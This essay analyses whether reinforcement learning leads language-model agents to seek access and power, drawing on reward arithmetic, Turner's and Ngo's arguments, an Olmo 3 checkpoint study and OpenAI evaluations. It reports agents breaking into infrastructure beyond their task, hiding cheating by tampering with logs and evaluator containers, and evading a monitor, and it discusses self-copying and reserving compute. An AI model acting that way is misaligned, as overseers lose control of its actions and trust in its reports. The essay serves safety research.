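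Developers have sometimes broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models during training. It saw no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful to monitors, though it expects that enough such pressure would. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8 percent of the written reasoning to the reward function while training Claude Mythos.

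### When a penalty outweighs the gain

Allowing for progress scores and missed violations, the earlier comparison of a penalty with a move's benefit becomes, for a rare out-of-scope step,

net push = (1 + w) × g − d × k.

Here g is how much the step raises the chance of success, w is the weight on an added progress score, d is the share of violations the grader catches, and k is the penalty for each one. The formula assumes the prover benefits from the step as much as the model does.

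For the password, g is 0.5. With a penalty of 1 and no progress score, the grader has to catch more than half of the logins before training discourages them. If the developer adds a progress score with a weight of 1, even a grader that catches every login only reduces the push toward logging in to zero. Progress scores therefore concentrate the pressure on useful access, unless the prover doesn't need that access or the developer raises the penalty to match.

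The grader may also catch a smaller share of logins as training goes on. Logins that it misses keep their full reward, so the model will tend to learn the ways of logging in that are hardest to detect. The loan experiment shows how this can happen, since the model used nationality in a form that the monitor didn't recognize.

Under MONA, the outcome doesn't count toward the reward for earlier steps, so even mild disapproval can discourage the login. This makes approval the most promising step score for reducing the pressure, but only if the overseer considers whether the step is within scope, judges it without seeing its result, and recognizes most violations. A correctness score reduces the pressure only if it doesn't count forbidden steps as correct, for example because it compares each step with what a rule-abiding expert would do.

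In August 2026, OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behavior across tasks and environments, and in its September guidelines it recommends tuning graders to penalize hacking. OpenAI doesn't report in either account how well this works. At the end of September, the company canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for external tools when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The cancellation doesn't show whether the penalties work, because it isn't a comparison of models trained with and without them.

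A developer can also reduce g, the benefit of the forbidden step, by making the step impossible or useless. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. If the password opens nothing, using it doesn't raise the chance of success, so the outcome reward gives the model no reason to keep trying it.

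## Whether the result is a skill, a habit or a goal

A developer can make a password useless in training, but not on every server that the model later encounters. What the model does there depends on what it has learned, which is the subject of premise 4. It may have learned a skill, which it uses when its task calls for it, or a habit, which familiar circumstances trigger whether or not seeking access helps. Or it may have learned a goal, in which case it values access apart from any task and chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to more access.

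A skill, a habit and a goal all lead to the same login when the login is useful, permitted and takes little effort. They lead to different behavior when one of those conditions fails, as in the date library example.

| | Skill | Habit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless: the prompt already contains the confirmed fix | Leaves the server alone | Logs in if the setting resembles those where logging in used to pay | Logs in, by an unfamiliar route if necessary |
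| Forbidden: the user rules out the server | Leaves it alone, if following the user matters more to the model than passing the tests | Logs in, unless it has also learned to stop at such instructions | Logs in if it expects to get away with it |
| Costly: the login takes half the remaining turns | Logs in only if that raises the chance of passing | Logs in about as often as before | Accepts a lower chance of passing in exchange for the access |

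Forbidding the login is the least informative of these tests, because a model for which access is not a goal in itself may still break the rule if its goal is to pass. Training can also produce different results for different actions, such as a habit of searching and a skill at logging in.

### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training by reward doesn't generally produce agents whose goal is reward. In one example, a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can by pressing a button. The resulting update strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash there, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but no update has strengthened thoughts about the button, so the robot has no particular reason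 to seize it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

Training keeps whatever scores well, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want to score well, just as natural selection favored genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as earning reward.

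This is less reassuring about access than about reward. If an agent can come to value whatever regularly accompanies reward, and access does so on many tasks, then the agent might come to value access.

The argument is also weaker for language models than for the robot. They learn from pretraining what reward is and what a grader does, so they can have thoughts about reward early enough for training to strengthen them. Turner left pretraining out of the post's analysis, but he did allow that a broad range of tasks might favor reward-focused thinking, as *Physics of RL* later argued. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer.

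The growing grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured fits this revised view better than the original one. Even so, writing loops in a style that a grader scores highly is much less extreme than giving up the task for the reward.

### Power for its own sake

Turner later applied the same reasoning to power. Developers train agents to complete tasks reliably, many tasks involve gaining some form of power, and each success strengthens the computations behind it. Some of these computations may then favor gaining power for its own sake, which he calls intrinsic power-seeking. Even without a long-term plan, such an agent could reserve a little more compute than it needs, just in case, or, more seriously, copy itself to another cluster and explain that this will help it serve the user.

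A model that gets access in order to finish the task and one that gets it because it wants access may take exactly the same steps in training. If they do, an outcome reward gives both the same score, and so does a step grader that sees only actions. Reward alone therefore doesn't determine which motive the model learns. The model could learn to want access, but this argument gives no reason to expect that motive over the other.

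Critics reply that the mild case looks like good judgment. An agent that faces unpredictable tasks on unreliable machines should keep some compute in reserve, just as people buy insurance they mostly don't use. Every agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and follow a routine, and the routine doesn't become a goal just because the agent no longer rethinks the reason for it each time. On this view, a few spare processors are evidence of intrinsic power-seeking only if the agent reserves them when it knows they won't help, or when it has to give up something more useful to get them.

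Ngo and colleagues base a similar prediction on the general rule that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently the goal correlates with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. They compare this to the human desire for social approval, which evolved because it correlated with genetic fitness.

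In the earlier coding examples, the rule usually favors the intended goal. Across the eight attempts at the date library, probing the environment has a correlation of 0.5 with success. Passing the tests has a correlation of 1 with the reward, because the reward is a score for passing them, so a goal of passing the tests should have the advantage. In the version with the missing data file, however, the only successful attempt is also the only one that uses the password, so a goal of gaining access fits the rewards equally well. Ngo and colleagues also point out that a model can learn several goals at once, so the better-correlated goal doesn't necessarily exclude the others.

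They also describe how training could preserve a goal that motivates power-seeking. A model with long-term goals of its own might realize that scoring well makes people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and makes training less likely to change its goals. It would then do its tasks well for that reason, and the reward would reinforce those goals. The model would have to know it is being trained and plan far beyond the current task. This account explains how such goals could survive training better than it explains how they would arise, since a model that simply wanted to do the task would earn the same reward.

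As evidence, Ngo and colleagues cite two studies of language models. Pan and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned to maximize the score in text-based social games took the most power-seeking actions. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Power may have helped models score higher in the games, which would make power-seeking a skill. Perez and colleagues measured what models said they wanted, which may differ from what they do.

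### Saved copies of Olmo 3

The most direct study of how such tendencies change during training uses Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released copies saved at many stages. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same test to 16 copies of the 7-billion-parameter version: one saved after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference optimization, 13 during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the finished model.

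The test was InstrumentalEval, which has 76 tasks that check whether a model would resist being switched off, break into computers, copy itself, conceal misbehavior, pretend to be aligned or deceive people. He et al. published it in 2025 to find out whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing different models can't easily answer that question, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and fine-tuning. Comparing copies of one model removes most of these differences.

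Each copy responded in text, and GPT-4o scored the response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental behavior. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

| Saved copy | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimization | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
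| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Finished model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rose during preference optimization and early reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting level. The evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the rise is weak. The five copies from steps 50 to 175 averaged 37 percent, about the same as the copy from just before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 comes from a single copy, whose count was only nine tasks higher than that of the copy saved 25 steps earlier.

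The decline is more convincing, because the rate fell at every later checkpoint they tested. They also tested two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter version and found a rate of 35.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4 percent at the end of training.

The reported p-values for the 7-billion-weight model's overall decline are inconsistent. The abstract gives 0.015 and 0.03 for two tests, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02, though all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple count also points to a decline. Between the first copy and the last, 13 tasks lost the instrumental label and 3 gained it. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this tilted toward losses would occur about 1 percent of the time.

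The scoring is a bigger problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 percent of responses on average, from 55 percent at step 200 to 88 percent for the finished model. But for every copy, the share of responses on which the judges disagreed was within four percentage points of the share that GPT-4o labeled instrumental. The average difference between the two judges' scores also nearly equaled GPT-4o's average score. The simplest explanation is that Gemini scored nearly everything close to zero. If so, agreement rose only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and the second judge provides no independent evidence of a decline.

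The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. According to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), rollouts during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The test questions may need less thought than competition mathematics, but the limit could have cut off many responses before the model reached a decision. If later copies reasoned for longer before proposing a plan, the instrumental rate could have fallen even if the plans they would eventually propose had not changed.

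The model also only described what it would do, and had no server to enter and nothing to acquire. One task was to explain how it would handle climate skeptics who plan to attend a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

### What Olmo 3 was trained to do

The result is weak evidence about agentic training, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data had no agentic category. The 104,869 prompts for its reasoning models consisted of 30,186 on following precise instructions, 30,186 on mathematics, 23,110 on programming and 21,387 on general chat. The model could write a program that passed its tests, but it didn't have to repair a project on a computer with logs, passwords and access to other machines. Gaining access or resources would almost never have raised its reward, so premise 1 mostly didn't hold.

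The study therefore tests a different claim, that reinforcement learning makes a model more power-seeking even when power doesn't help with the training tasks. The decline is some evidence against that claim. Alparslan and colleagues note that rewarding a model for correctness in mathematics or programming gives it little direct incentive to acquire resources.

The reason the rate fell is less clear. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a constraint keeping the model close to a reference model may have helped. Preference optimization includes such a constraint, but the rate fell during reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* reports that its engineers removed the KL penalty, which serves the same purpose, from that stage. Another possible cause is the general chat data, which made up about a fifth of the prompts. A separate language model scored the quality of the responses to those prompts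 and may have given alarming answers low scores, although nobody has tested this.

The 32-billion-weight model's score on the institute's broader safety tests also rose, from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 68.8 after 750 steps and 83.6 after the institute extended training to 2,300 steps, even though the training prompts had no safety category. The lower instrumental rate could therefore be part of a general shift in how the model responds to questionable requests. Such a shift might not affect an agent that needs a file from a server and has never received a questionable request.

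A better test would count the unnecessary logins made by each copy of the model saved during training on agentic tasks, as in the proposed experiment on task diversity.

### When instructions stop the move

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that does measure actions. It records how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks from which the attack began. In preliminary experiments, running the model with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user's request) could reduce this rate to less than a hundredth of its level with the shorter, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models. The report attributes the production harness and prompt to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another.

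The production prompt tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If the model had a habit of breaking into servers whatever its instructions, the drop would not have been so large. After training, the model could evidently still attempt these hacking tasks without compromising other systems, at least under those conditions.

It is harder to tell whether this ability is a conditional skill or a habit that instructions suppress. A model with a conditional skill can apply the concepts of what access is for and who may grant it to boundaries it hasn't seen before. If instructions only suppress a habit, the model stops when it reads a familiar sentence about staying in bounds and starts again when the sentence is missing. Agents in the attack often recognized that Hugging Face was outside their scope and continued anyway. That counts against the conditional skill, because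 without an instruction they could still identify the boundary but respected it much less.

A reward-seeking model could also produce the drop. It might take the production prompt as a sign that its grader rewards caution. Højmark and colleagues' late copy similarly stopped using a forbidden tool when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

A model with a goal of gaining power might obey the prompt too, if it expected closer supervision in production. Some of the models' other behavior makes this explanation less likely. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating by erasing output, tampering with message logs or inserting code into the evaluator's container, but they described these attempts openly in their reasoning. They mostly tried to fool the automated graders and rarely tried to mislead human reviewers. An agent protecting a secret long-term goal would have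 more reason to worry about the people who could shut it down than about the graders.

OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so part of the drop may come from differences in the available tools rather than the instructions. The company doesn't publish the rates and says only that the propensity "can" drop this far, which may describe the best case. If 20 percent of runs compromised other infrastructure under the generic prompt, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one run in 500 doing so.

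Three changes to the prompt would help separate the explanations. Testers could keep the production harness and remove only the sentences about boundaries. They could express the boundary in an unfamiliar way, such as a server file listing who may log in, which would stop a model with a conditional skill but not necessarily one that responds to familiar wording. They could also leave out any prohibition and supply the confirmed answer. A model that seeks access only when it needs it should then not seek it, whereas a habit that the prohibition had suppressed should return.

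### The comparison with natural selection

Turner and colleagues mention researchers who point out that reinforcement learning agents need not have humanlike instincts for seeking power. This is correct, but how reassuring it is depends on what in our evolutionary history produced those instincts and whether training includes anything similar.

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
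| What is copied | Genes, from parents to offspring | Nothing from one rollout to another; each update changes weights that all later rollouts use |
| Whether resources carry over | Food stores, land and allies can benefit an organism later, and its descendants | A reset usually deletes whatever a rollout gained |
| Whether competitors take from each other | Often, because food and territory are scarce | Seldom, because rollouts usually run in separate containers |
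| How long selection runs | Roughly 12,000 generations for our species alone, at 25 years each | 750 to 2,300 updates for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model |

The strongest objection to inferring acquisitiveness in models from acquisitiveness in humans is that resources mostly don't carry over from one rollout to the next. Our ancestors often had reason to want more than they needed at the moment, because extra food could get them through the winter or feed a child. Resetting the environment between rollouts removes most of that reason, although notes and keys did outlast rollouts on OpenAI's shared package server.

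The inference is also weaker because the agents don't compete directly. An organism can gain by taking territory from a rival, while a coding agent usually can't reach the containers of the agents attempting the same task. GRPO does compare their scores, however, and an agent that succeeds alone gets a larger advantage than one of several that succeed. If all the agents could reach a shared server, an agent that succeeded after breaking the others' tools would be reinforced more strongly than one that succeeded alongside them. This gives developers a reason to keep rollouts apart even when no single agent can escape, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly helped one another.

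Evolution and training also differ in what they copy, but this matters less. A rollout has no offspring, so training doesn't favor a desire for offspring or for staying alive after the task. But premise 2 requires only some process that makes successful behavior more common. Training does this more directly than evolution in one respect, because an update stores what was learned from one rollout in the weights used for the next, while a child doesn't genetically inherit what its parents learned.

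People may also learn some of their acquisitiveness during their lifetimes. They value money, for example, which is probably too recent for people to have evolved a specific desire for it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests that people acquire many of their values through a process like reinforcement learning, though evolution shaped the brain's reward system. If people can learn to want money for its own sake, a model doesn't need an evolutionary history to learn something similar.

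Models can also pick up human motives in pretraining. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they learn from, and use these representations to imitate those people. A model can therefore learn acquisitive behavior from human text before any reward selects for it. Reinforcement learning then only needs to make that behavior more common.

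The short duration of training also gives little protection against a simple tendency. If each update raises the odds of a move by 1 percent, the move goes from 1 percent of rollouts to half of them in about 460 updates, fewer than the institute used for either version of its largest reasoning model. Duration plausibly matters more for something as complex as human ambition, which combines many emotions and abilities that evolution had to build. But a pretrained model already has many of the relevant abilities, such as planning and knowing how computers work.

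Evolution also shows that selection can turn a means into an end. People want food, status and approval even when these do nothing for their genetic fitness, and many keep accumulating wealth long after they have enough. This makes it more plausible that a trained model could seek power for its own sake. But humans evolved in conditions where resources carried over from one day to the next and rivals fought over them, and most current training lacks both conditions. Resources would carry over in training if a developer let agents keep money or servers from one task to the next and rewarded them for results over the whole series.
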